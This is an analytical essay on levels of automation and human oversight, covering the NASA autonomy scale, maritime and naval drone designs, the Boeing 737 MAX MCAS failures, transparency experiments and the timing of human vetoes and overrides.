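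Van Tuijn and colleagues label the NASA levels by how engaged the human must be. A human is in the loop if he or she must stay active in every step from observing to acting, and on the loop if it's enough to monitor and be able to intervene. They call level 4 "in the loop", which departs from the usual definition because the automation can go ahead without the human's choice. The human is meant to pick a task, but if he or she picks nothing in time, the automation carries out the one it ranks highest, so an officer who is looking at something else has in effect agreed to a manoeuvre.

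### Autonomy without levels

Rødseth and Wennersberg think autonomy has no degrees, so it's a mistake to look for the right line on a scale. They call a process autonomous if engineers have designed and verified the automation to control it without human help under certain conditions. A ship's autopilot is autonomous when the officer knows there is nothing ahead to hit. In waters with obstacles it is only automatic, and the officer has to keep judging whether it is safe to leave on. Connecting it to an anti-collision radar that gives enough warning makes it autonomous again until the alarm sounds.

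Whether there is enough warning depends on two times. One is the maximum response time (TMR), the longest an operator needs to understand the situation and take control safely. The other is the minimum deadline (TDL), the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. Rødseth and Wennersberg require TDL to be greater than TMR. They think an operator in a remote control centre very likely needs less than a minute, and they give twenty minutes as an example for a crew asleep at night. If the radar can guarantee five clear minutes, a ship with the same software is autonomous when an operator is on duty ashore but not when it relies on a sleeping crew.

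The one-minute figure is uncertain, since it rests partly on driving experiments that suggested seven seconds may be enough in a car. A more serious problem is that the automation has to detect when its own forecast has become unreliable. If it misses a fishing boat, it will probably also fail to wake anyone.

Still, this scheme separates independent operation from the loss of information and override, two things that NASA's computer-primary band combines. Within the stated conditions, the automation controls the ship and nobody has to watch, but it must alert a person early enough for that person to take over. Rødseth and Wennersberg doubt that shipowners would want less human control than this. A ship's orders change during a voyage, the law will probably continue to require a captain with some control, and few owners would leave such a valuable asset with no means of supervising it.

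They also note that a ship has many processes to automate besides navigation. Fire protection may have to be autonomous for the whole voyage, and navigation only where the collision warnings are good enough.

### Four naval experts and a mixed design

In the TNO study, Van Tuijn and colleagues tested whether one level should apply across a whole task, using the case of a fleet of uncrewed surveillance boats. A research programme of the Dutch Ministry of Defence funded the work. The researchers designed one way of working at NASA level 4, where the automation proposes tasks and the human chooses, and another at level 6, where the human sets goals and the automation generates and carries out the tasks. Two experts in naval operations tried a separate screen interface for each in a three-step scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat.

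The experts saw strengths in both levels, depending on the situation, so the team built a third design that mixed them. The system gathers, filters and prioritises the data at level 6, but the operator can call up the detail. It offers a first interpretation with reasons, which the operator can check against an unfiltered view. It also ranks the possible actions and explains the ranking, and the operator can overrule it or add another action. The system carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of one another's way, but it waits for a human before any safety-critical or escalatory action. Planners can lock those actions before the mission so that nobody can switch them to automatic partway through. Two more experts then evaluated this design by a similar method.

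According to the abstract, the evaluation "confirmed" that mixed levels best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities. Four people are too few to confirm that. If only half of all naval experts preferred a mixed design, four experts picked at random would still all prefer it one time in sixteen. The evidence is weaker still, because only two of the four judged the mixed design, and they judged it for the team that had built it. Van Tuijn and colleagues report only preferences, not how fast or how accurately anybody responded. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they concede that the claims for the mixed design still need a full evaluation. Such sessions can turn up problems early, and they give some reason to doubt that officers would want one level for everything.

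The design itself is inconsistent about dangerous actions. In one description, the system executes them only after a human approves. In another, it executes them after approval *or* when a visible countdown runs out. If the operator faints, the boat does nothing provocative under the first rule but may under the second. The team lists confusion about who is in control among the likely disadvantages of mixing modes, and the written design is already unclear on this point.

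### The Defense Science Board's objection

The TNO team kept the levels and mixed them. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels. The task force objected mainly to how people used them. Shneiderman quotes its finding that levels had been unproductive as "a scientific grounding for a developmental roadmap". The armed services had taken terms for describing who does what at a given moment and used them as development milestones on the way to the highest level.

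The task force thought that designing for levels led to bad machines, because engineers trying to reach the next level work on what the computer can do and pay less attention to how it and its operator will work together. The resulting automation performs well in the conditions its designers foresaw but fails outside them, and the military then needs extra people to compensate. The task force also objected to giving a whole vehicle one level. A drone may take off and follow its route by itself while a human studies the pictures and decides what they show. These jobs overlap, and the division of labour can change during a mission.

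The task force proposed that, instead of using levels, designers examine a system in three ways. They would consider who uses the automation, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander. They would track how work is divided from launch to landing. They would also ask whether each gain makes something else worse, for instance whether a planner that finds the best route in familiar conditions makes it harder to adapt to a surprise. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, repeated the recommendation.

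Much of this criticism does not apply to the NASA scale, which gives each function its own level. The part about working together does apply, because the NASA table divides the jobs between the human and the computer but contains very little about what each needs from the other while doing them.

### The human work that a level leaves out

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich mainly argue that a level of autonomy specifies who does a task but leaves out what they call interdependence. People and machines often do a job well only because each can make up for what the other lacks. One of their examples is a walking robot that has to plan its footsteps.

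Suppose such a robot has to cross a pile of rubble. Its software can plan every step to the far side, so a designer could reasonably assign footstep planning to the computer at a high level. But the operator, looking through the robot's camera, may notice that one of the blocks is loose. To act on this, the operator has to see the planned steps before the robot takes them, have some idea of how the robot will move if one step changes, and be able to shift that step without planning the whole route by hand. The level doesn't specify any of these needs, so a team that designed from it alone might leave out the footstep display because the computer does the planning.

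Johnson and his co-authors recommend that the team design for three properties instead. *Observability* means that each party can see what matters about the other's state and intentions. *Predictability* means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does. All three apply in both directions, since the operator may also need to tell the robot that they have ruled out a block.

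Two of these, observability and directability, correspond roughly to information access and override, which disappear at the top of the NASA scale. But observability and directability don't decline as the machine improves. A better footstep planner still benefits from someone who can spot a loose block, and that person needs the same display as before. The NASA table has no column for predictability, though the NASA questionnaire included a related question about how good a mental model a human could form of a function.

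This approach has drawbacks that may not be obvious from its examples. Every link between the parties takes time and attention. One operator can check the footsteps of one robot but can hardly check those of twenty, and a robot on a poor radio link may be unable to send its plan. Designers still have to decide how much of each of the three desirable properties is worth the effort. Jamieson and Skraaning criticize levels, but they also warn against replacing them with another single idea, such as teamwork or trust.

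### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that a machine can gain autonomy without the human losing control. He thinks Sheridan and Verplank's list misled designers because it had only one dimension, running from human control to automation, so more of one meant less of the other. Shneiderman puts human control and automation on separate axes, so a system can be high on both.

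All four corners of his diagram contain examples. Bicycles and pianos have high human control and little automation, which their users prefer. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated and leave the human almost no control. The corner where he wants most designs to go combines high automation with high control. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but gives the surgeon more control than a hand-held knife, allowing more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

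Shneiderman doesn't share Johnson's idea of a partnership. He says computers are not teammates or "co-active partners" and should simply support what people are trying to do. This difference hardly matters for information and override, because both want the human to be able to see what the machine is doing and change it.

His argument against the one-line scale depends on what "control" covers. The surgeon controls where the cut goes but not the individual motor movements that produce it. If control means getting the result one wants, automation can increase it. But for any single decision, either the person or the computer must have final authority. If the computer may start an abort without waiting for the crew, the crew can't be guaranteed a chance to veto it first. Sheridan and Verplank meant their table for a single decision, where the trade-off they described is real. Designers went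 wrong when they extended the table to a whole system.

Shneiderman accepts that some cases leave no time for human intervention, and lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons. He wants these to be designed and tested extremely carefully, and monitored once they are in use. He also thinks humans can have too much control. For example, pilots can't engage reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground, and few passengers would want them to be able to override this. His argument therefore supports a narrower claim than his slogan of high control with high automation. The two can go together and often do, but not when the action is very fast or a human mistake would be deadly.

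### Replies to the critics

Critics also object on empirical grounds. If levels are to guide design, a designer should be able to predict from a system's level how its operators will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, doubt that anyone can. They re-examined an influential review by Onnasch and colleagues, which had pooled 18 experiments and found that the degree of automation did predict operator performance. Only four of the 18 included anyone other than students. In those four, performance on routine work rose with automation in one study, fell in another and showed no trend in the other two.

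Jamieson and Skraaning added a result from licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. As the plant automated more procedures, the operators' performance and workload showed no trend, but their situation awareness improved. This counts against the view that a person's grasp of events has to shrink as the computer takes over. However, five experiments are not many, and the fifth was unpublished and came from the critics themselves. Studies of professionals also tend to be small, so the experiments may have missed some real trends.

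They report that practitioners had trouble with levels too. Several airlines at first had policies that ranked cockpit automation in a fixed hierarchy, but dropped the ranking after experience with it, because pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. At a drilling industry workshop in 2014, a software architect whose technical group had reviewed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

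Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defends levels while agreeing that the experiments conflict and that research should move towards realistic work. He would keep levels because they are handy and because human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and he wants finer-grained versions that might predict more. He also counts SAE's adoption of a taxonomy as a sign that levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that researchers have had 65 years to prove the idea, and that the lack of a replacement is no evidence for it. They seem right about prediction, but SAE's levels can be useful for telling a regulator what a car is supposed to do even if they don't help predict how its driver will behave.

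Wickens (2017), who co-authored the four-function model of 2000, is more hopeful. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, he argues that a trade-off model of the degree of automation, simplified in some ways and elaborated in others, can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

Sheridan concedes the most. In his later book, which O'Reilly carries online, he responds to the criticism that the levels gave designers no guidance by saying that such guidance "was never intended in the original paper". Shneiderman cites Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In the journal issue that EE World describes, Sheridan argues that a science of dividing work between people and automation may be unachievable, and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. The scale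 is easier to defend if it was only meant to describe the options, but engineers still have to find out by testing which option works.

Some engineers still use levels for that purpose. In *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) at Airbus Defence and Space cite the objections but argue that interface designers still have to know what the human and the computer are each doing and how they depend on each other. Their scheme has six levels for each of four functions. For example, a tool for sequencing arriving aircraft might analyse traffic at the top level while air traffic controllers give pilots their instructions by voice, at level 0. The team describes the scheme as a first version and had not yet validated it.

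### Whether the human has to lose information and override

At both of the Airbus scheme's two highest levels for action, the system carries out the full sequence. The operator can monitor and interrupt it at level 4 but can do neither at level 5. NASA's step from act level 7 to 8 is similar, since the computer already executes on its own at 7 and the human merely loses the override at 8. A law linking autonomy to the loss of information and override would require the machine's independence to *cause* that loss, but in these steps the loss is just part of the level's definition.

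The loss of information and the loss of override can also occur separately. A designer could hide how a system filters its data and still let the operator interrupt it, which in the Airbus scheme means level 5 for acquiring information and level 4 for acting. Conversely, engineers may receive full readings from a satellite that no longer accepts commands. A system can also hide only some of its information. In Ruscio and colleagues' air traffic example, the top level shows the controller the results of the analysis but conceals the criteria behind it.

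Some losses of information and override are still unavoidable. An airbag has to inflate before the driver could decide whether to veto it, and an override afterwards is useless. An undersea vehicle with no cable may be unable to report until it surfaces. Someone in charge of six ships can't read every instrument on all of them, so the software has to filter what it shows or the operator will miss the reading that matters.

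But none of these reasons justifies removing as much information and override as NASA's top levels do. When there is too little time for a veto, a cardiologist can still set in advance the heart rate at which a defibrillator fires, and read its record afterwards. When a link is broken, a system can still keep a report and send it later. Limited attention is a reason to filter the main screen, but the naval design did this while keeping the detail available on request. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX, which its designers left out of the user manual, and for which pilots got no training in switching to manual override. The system may have had to act too quickly to ask the pilots first, but that was no reason to leave it out of the manual.

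So the losses of information and override at the top of the NASA scale are mostly design choices, though short response times do put a physical limit on vetoes. A designer who sets a function at act level 6 because the crew can't respond in time should have a separate reason for setting observe at level 7.

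## What does the human stop seeing as the level rises?

As a system moves up the NASA scale, its crew can see less, going from every reading on board to a single light and then to nothing. The table below combines the scale's four columns to list these losses in one order, though they could occur in a different order in a real system.

The middle column follows an invented case in which a spacecraft is slowly leaking fuel. Its tank has two gauges, one stuck at 80% and the other reading 71% and falling, and the software uses the stuck one.

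| What the human sees | The leaking tank | What the human can no longer detect |
|---|---|---|
| All the raw data | Both gauges, among hundreds of other readings | Only faults that no sensor picks up |
| All the data, with highlights | Both gauges, with the stuck one highlighted | Nothing more, though the falling gauge is easier to miss |
| Filtered data | The stuck gauge alone | A sound reading that the filter threw out |
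| Filtered and ranked data | The stuck gauge, far down a list | A warning sign ranked too low for anyone to reach in time |
| Results without reasons | "Enough fuel for two burns" | A bad reading or a faulty step behind a plausible answer |
| Reports the system judges relevant | No report, because 80% is normal | A problem that the system takes for normal operation |
| A flag that the program is running | A green light | Any mistake that leaves the program running |
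| Nothing | A blank panel | A program that has stopped |

People often find an error by comparing two things that should agree, such as two gauges, or a result and the readings behind it. Each higher level of autonomy tends to remove something they could compare. When the screen shows all the raw data, an engineer who looks at both gauges will see that they differ, though finding them among hundreds of other numbers may take a while. Highlighting draws attention to the gauge that is wrong, but the correct one is still on the screen for anyone who has doubts.

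Filtering is a bigger change, because once the software has dropped the falling gauge as an outlier, the engineer can't find the leak by watching the screen more closely. The engineer needs other evidence, such as a record of how long the engine has fired. When the software gives only its conclusion, the engineer may find "enough fuel for two burns" surprising but has nothing to check it against. At the last step, the engineer can't tell whether the program is still working, and may not learn of the leak until the engine fails to light.

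### Less information, later information and chosen information

The list mixes three changes that can happen separately. A system may show the human less information, show it later, or decide for itself what to show.

Showing the crew less information can be fairly harmless. A designer might, for example, decide never to show the temperatures of individual valves. The crew knows these are missing, because they are left out every day, and can ask an engineer for them if something seems wrong.

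At act level 6, the computer reports every action to the crew, but only after beginning it. Even a complete and accurate report could come too late to help the crew do anything except work out what went wrong.

At act level 7 of the NASA scale, the system chooses what to show, so the crew's information depends on the system's own analysis. Unlike the ten-level list, the NASA scale has no level at which the computer reports on request, so a crew that becomes suspicious has no guaranteed way to ask for information.

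This kind of reporting makes silence hard to interpret. If a system must report everything it does, silence means it has either done nothing or lost its connection, and a test message every minute would distinguish the two. If the system reports only what it considers relevant, silence could also mean that it acted and treated the action as routine, rightly or wrongly. A test message can't show whether it was right, because the connection works in either case.

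The software's mistake and its failure to warn the crew may also have the same cause. In the leaking spacecraft, the software uses the stuck gauge to calculate the remaining fuel, then uses the result to decide whether to warn the crew. It's therefore least likely to warn them when the wrong result looks most plausible. A separate monitor with its own gauge would help, as would letting the crew check the raw readings whenever they want.

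### What a green light is worth

How much the "program functioning" flag at Proud and colleagues' observe level 7 should reassure anyone depends on how many faults it catches.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 hour in 1,000, that the flag catches 30% of faults, and that it never goes out by mistake. In 10,000 hours, about 10 will contain a fault. The flag goes out in 3 of those and stays green in the other 7. It also stays green in the 9,990 healthy hours, so 7 of the 9,997 green hours contain a fault:

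P(fault | green) = (0.001 × 0.70) / (0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999) ≈ 0.0007

The crew should put the chance of a fault at 0.10% before looking at the flag and at about 0.07% after seeing green, so they learn very little from the light. A flag that caught 95% of faults would reduce the chance to about 0.005%, or one hour in 20,000. Both flags would look the same on the panel, and the crew could tell which one they had only by finding out about missed faults some other way.

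*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists four things an overseer needs to know about a system in a given situation: whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the limits of its programming, and whether its actions will meet the overseer's goals. A flag that shows only whether a program is running covers at most the first of these, so it will probably miss a lot, such as a program running normally on bad data.

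### A ship on the wrong course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its crew had relied for more than a day on a display that hid bad data. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* describes how an electronic chart combined satellite positions with other navigation data to show the ship relative to its planned route. When the satellite signal failed, the system fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The chart kept showing the ship on course while the ship drifted many miles off its route.

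The chart was easy to read, which was part of the problem. In the table's terms, the crew had a result without reasons, because the chart showed neither the readings behind the position nor how good those readings were. A navigator who had the satellite and dead-reckoning positions side by side could have seen them diverge, or seen that one had disappeared.

The crew had sources of information besides the display, but according to Lee and Seppelt, they also failed to heed other boats in the area, lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water. A better chart would have made the error easier to notice, but someone would still have had to look for it.

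Lee and Seppelt point out that automation can also remove information that nobody thought of as data. When paper mills moved their operators into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had used to judge the process. Paper charts had a similar hidden use, because mariners plotting a position together checked each other's work and discussed what they were unsure of.

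### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's manual didn't mention a flight-control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), so early pilots didn't know about it. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it could start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it.

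In October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the Lion Air crash, found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in flight manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond. The pilots could see a wheel beside them turn as the stabiliser moved, but the wheel also turns by itself in normal flight, and the display didn't show that MCAS was the cause.

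The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing's software activated the alert only on aircraft with an optional sensor display, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked. The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had known about this since 2017 and kept delivering aircraft without a working alert. The computers had two readings that could have exposed the fault, but the crew saw neither the readings nor a warning that they disagreed.

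The alert might not have saved Flight 610 once it was in the air, since it would not have identified MCAS or a remedy. But another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. The Indonesian investigators noted that without the alert, that crew could not report the disagreement between the sensors, and maintenance staff could not use it to help find the bad one.

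The information Boeing gave airlines about MCAS after the first crash was not enough to prevent the second. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the instructions required, but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand.

### The case for showing less

The Lion Air pilots also had too many warnings. The false reading that set off MCAS also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Indonesian investigators listed these alerts among the things the crew could not manage effectively. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that when Boeing tested how pilots would respond to MCAS acting by mistake, it had not simulated the other alerts that a bad sensor would cause. The test pilots therefore faced a much clearer situation than the Lion Air crew.

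Engineers use the term alarm flooding when so many alarms go off at once that they hide the few that matter, even though each one gives the operator some information. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, the running flag also goes out by mistake in 1% of healthy hours. In 10,000 hours, the crew now gets about 100 false alarms and 3 real ones, so about 3% of alarms are real. A crew that learns to ignore the flag would be responding reasonably to most of the alarms.

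Some experiments suggest that extra explanation can also do harm. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies that varied how much information a software agent gave people about its plans, reasons, predictions or uncertainty. In one, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent recommended route changes. They accepted the fewest bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also gave how long ago the fog was reported, the advantage over a bare recommendation was no longer statistically significant. In a separate route-planning experiment, people used more fuel when they saw reasons and predictions than when they saw reasons alone.

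Bhaskara also suggests that overload could explain the results of a study in which people monitored a robot in a military squad. They understood the robot best when the display showed its reasons and predicted outcomes, and less well when the display also showed uncertainty. But the difference between those two displays wasn't statistically significant, so this study is weak evidence for overload.

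These findings support filtering the main screen, especially when a person has only seconds to act, but not removing the option to call up the detail, an option the Dutch naval design kept.

### Experiments with reasons and uncertainty

Researchers use "transparency" for displays that let people see a system's plans, reasons and expectations. Experiments give weaker support than expected for the idea that restoring this information helps people reject bad advice, as it should if losing it makes errors harder to detect.

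The most favourable result comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while an agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest display showed only the basic plan. The second added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and how well it suited the environment. The third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

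The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions on each display because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted. Showing the agent's reasons and showing its uncertainty both helped people catch these errors, and according to Bhaskara, neither increased response times or workload.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a larger test of a similar task with 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions, with 25 seconds in each to choose between two vehicles. The software's advice was right 75% of the time. On half the missions, the display showed only how the software weighed speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. On the other half, the display also showed the software's scores for each vehicle and the environmental factors behind them.

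The next table compares the two experiments. The percentages for Mercado and colleagues' simplest display are worked back from the improvements that Bhaskara reports.

| Experiment and display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues: less transparency | 85% | 72% |
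| More transparency | 91% | 73% |

Tatasciore and colleagues' fuller display helped students accept good advice but made almost no difference to how often they rejected bad advice. (The table covers students who saw no confidence rating, but those who saw one had almost the same results.) With the fuller display, students took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7 to make a correct decision and rated their workload slightly lower, at 4.2 instead of 4.5 on a ten-point scale. They also became more inclined to agree with the software, whether it was right or wrong.

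This result is especially discouraging because the errors were visible. When the software left out a factor such as rain, its chart had no rain symbol, though the map still showed one. When it miscalculated a factor, the chart showed the wrong number. The students could have found these mistakes by comparing the chart with the map, but they still accepted about a quarter of the bad recommendations.

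Mercado and colleagues may have found more benefit for several reasons. Their agent was wrong more often, which may have encouraged people to check. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information on the study's displays was always accurate, so participants never had to detect a faulty explanation. Finally, a note about fog shows people where to look for an error, while a list of reasons may mainly make the advice seem well founded.

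A general confidence rating doesn't seem to help the way a note about fog does. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half their students a label with each recommendation, saying whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students paid attention to the label. On the fuller display, they rejected 75% of wrong advice labelled "somewhat" confident but only 67% of wrong advice labelled "highly" confident. The labels made them more suspicious in some cases and less suspicious in others, with no overall gain.

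The effect of transparency also depends on how often the system is right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues (2024) varied the system's reliability between 65% and 90%. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the system was often wrong, but not when it was usually right. This is awkward for designers, because a system that has earned a high level of autonomy will presumably be right most of the time.

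Reviews of transparency reach different conclusions depending on what they count. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found fewer errors with transparency. The effect was -1.02 in routine tasks and -0.44 when the automation failed (presumably in standard deviations), so the benefit was less than half as large when oversight matters most. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a separate meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

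According to Short, the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) found an overall improvement with transparency, but more transparency did not always bring more improvement. Short adds that no study had reported a statistically significant fall in accuracy. However, Tatasciore and colleagues cite a study by Bhaskara and others in which people with more transparency became worse at telling good advice from bad.

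Short tested the effect of restoring the raw data in two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants. People used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether a school should close, and only some of them saw the data behind the forecast. Participants trusted the forecast highly either way. The data seemed to help most when the forecast was less reliable, but Short describes these results only as trends.

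Explanations in ordinary language have not clearly solved the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more, but much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

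Across these studies, transparency usually adds little time or effort. One route-planning experiment in Bhaskara's review found that people took longer to decide when they had more information, but most of the others found no change or faster decisions. However, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency reduced how much people checked the automation, without making their decisions more accurate. On high-risk missions, people checked more and were better at rejecting wrong advice. A display that gives reasons may save time partly because people read the reasons instead of checking the facts. If so, an overseer would need a prompt to check as well as more information.

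## What can the human still stop or undo?

When a machine is about to make a mistake, the person overseeing it may be able to withhold permission, stop the action during a countdown, or reverse it afterwards, or they may have no way to intervene. The act column of the NASA scale includes all four arrangements, which differ most when the person doesn't respond.

| Arrangement | NASA act level | What happens if nobody responds | Main risk of an absent operator |
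|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 3 | The machine waits | A necessary action never happens |
| Veto within a time limit | 4 and 5 | The machine acts when the time runs out | A wrong action goes ahead |
| Override after execution | 6 and 7 | The action stands | A wrong action goes on doing harm |
| No override | 8 | The same as if somebody had responded | None, since an operator who was present could do nothing either |

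### What silence means

A machine that needs approval to act does nothing if the operator objects, has left the room or never received the request. This is safe only if waiting is safe. For example, a sprinkler system that needed a watchman's permission would not respond to a fire while he was out.

Under a veto, an operator's silence can mean that they have studied the action and agree with it, or that they are asleep. A designer could make the machine ask operators to confirm that they are watching. But if the machine then acts only when someone confirms, the veto has become an approval, and a necessary action may again fail to happen.

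The last human contribution to an attack can be an omission. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal scholar, writes in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, that the crucial moment is when a person acts, or does not act, and violent action can no longer be called back. A log will record a button press, but if the person let a countdown expire, it may not show whether they judged the target or never looked at it.

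An override after execution usually has no countdown and remains possible for as long as the action can be undone, which may be a day or no time at all. In their design for uncrewed naval boats, van Tuijn and colleagues allow the operator to override routine manoeuvres afterwards only "where physically feasible". If the operator doesn't respond, the action stands, whether they are content with it or haven't heard about it.

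When there is no override, the human's last decision is whether to start the machine. Roorda thinks that, for a weapon, this decision can meet most of the legal requirements. In NATO's targeting process, planners reject a weapon for a particular target if they judge that it can't meet operational or legal standards, and a commander can set stricter limits on a unit that may not be able to comply during the attack. He argues that the weapon need not be able to weigh civilian harm as long as people decide under what circumstances to let it operate. This works only as far as the planners can foresee those circumstances. If a bus drives into the area after launch and nobody can recall the weapon, its response depends on what its designers built in.

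### Reversible and irreversible actions

Replacing a veto with a later override can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the action. Suppose a surveillance drone chooses the wrong route. An operator with a veto can stop it before it turns, while one with only an override may find it two minutes down the wrong leg and send it back, losing about four minutes and some fuel. A designer could reasonably accept that loss to spare the operator a prompt at every turn.

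Suppose instead that the drone fires a missile at a friendly vehicle. An operator with a veto can prevent the launch, while an operator with only an override can perhaps prevent a second launch, since the first missile is already in flight. Both systems would be at act level 6 on the NASA scale if they allowed an override afterwards, but in the second case the override would be almost useless.

Designers can sometimes divide an action so that the irreversible part comes last. Arming a weapon and firing it are separate steps, and an armed weapon can presumably be made safe again. A drone that armed itself automatically but needed a person's approval to fire would save some time and still leave the irreversible step under human control.

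### The time condition

To stop or undo an action, a person has to notice it, work out what is wrong and respond, all before the opportunity closes:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to respond < time remaining

Suppose a chemical plant's computer opens the wrong valve, and a tank will overflow in 60 seconds. The operator takes 20 seconds to notice, 30 to work out which valve is responsible and 15 to close it. That makes 65 seconds, so the tank overflows. A louder alarm that cut the time to notice to 5 seconds would let the operator close the valve with 10 seconds to spare. If the tank were going to overflow in 40 seconds, no alarm would help, because finding and closing the valve takes 45.

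The condition is similar to Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule for ships, which requires the automation to be able to predict further ahead than the time the crew takes to respond. When the human has a veto, the countdown sets how long they have to use it, and the designer can extend it only if the hazard leaves enough time. It often won't during a spacecraft's ascent or entry, when Proud and colleagues think many decisions may be needed within milliseconds.

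### How long drivers take to regain control

Some of the best measurements of human response come from cars that steer themselves. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from a warning, or from the event that required a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

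The studies reported 520 averages for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 83 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that they needed that long.

The next table gives the average effects from studies that directly compared two conditions. The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies.

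| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second take-over instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning instead of no warning | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound instead of a purely visual warning | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers with more time tended to use it, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Take-over times therefore reflect both how quickly drivers can act and how quickly they think they need to.

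A phone probably delays drivers in large part because it occupies their hands. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive the warning and think about it. A better display would do little for a driver who already understood the problem but still had to put the phone down.

These averages probably understate how long drivers would take to respond in a real emergency. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, and practice made them faster. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, and only five studies used real cars. Averages hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Where the average was longer, times tended to vary more between drivers.

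A fast response may not be a safe one. In some experiments, drivers who were short of time or mentally overloaded reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously. Response time is also measured only until the driver first acts, when the car is not necessarily safe yet. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results can't establish how much time a driver needs for safety. They recommend sensors that look further ahead, which would give drivers more time instead of trying to make them respond faster.

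### Four chances multiplied

Responding in time is only one of the things that have to go right. The person must first be informed of the action and recognise that it is wrong, and the action must still be reversible when they respond. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of correcting a mistake is their product:

P(correction) = P(informed) × P(recognises) × P(responds in time) × P(still reversible)

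The figures below are invented. For a veto, "still reversible" means that the action can still be prevented.

| NASA act level | Informed | Recognises | Responds in time | Still reversible | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: veto | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 6: override, always informed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
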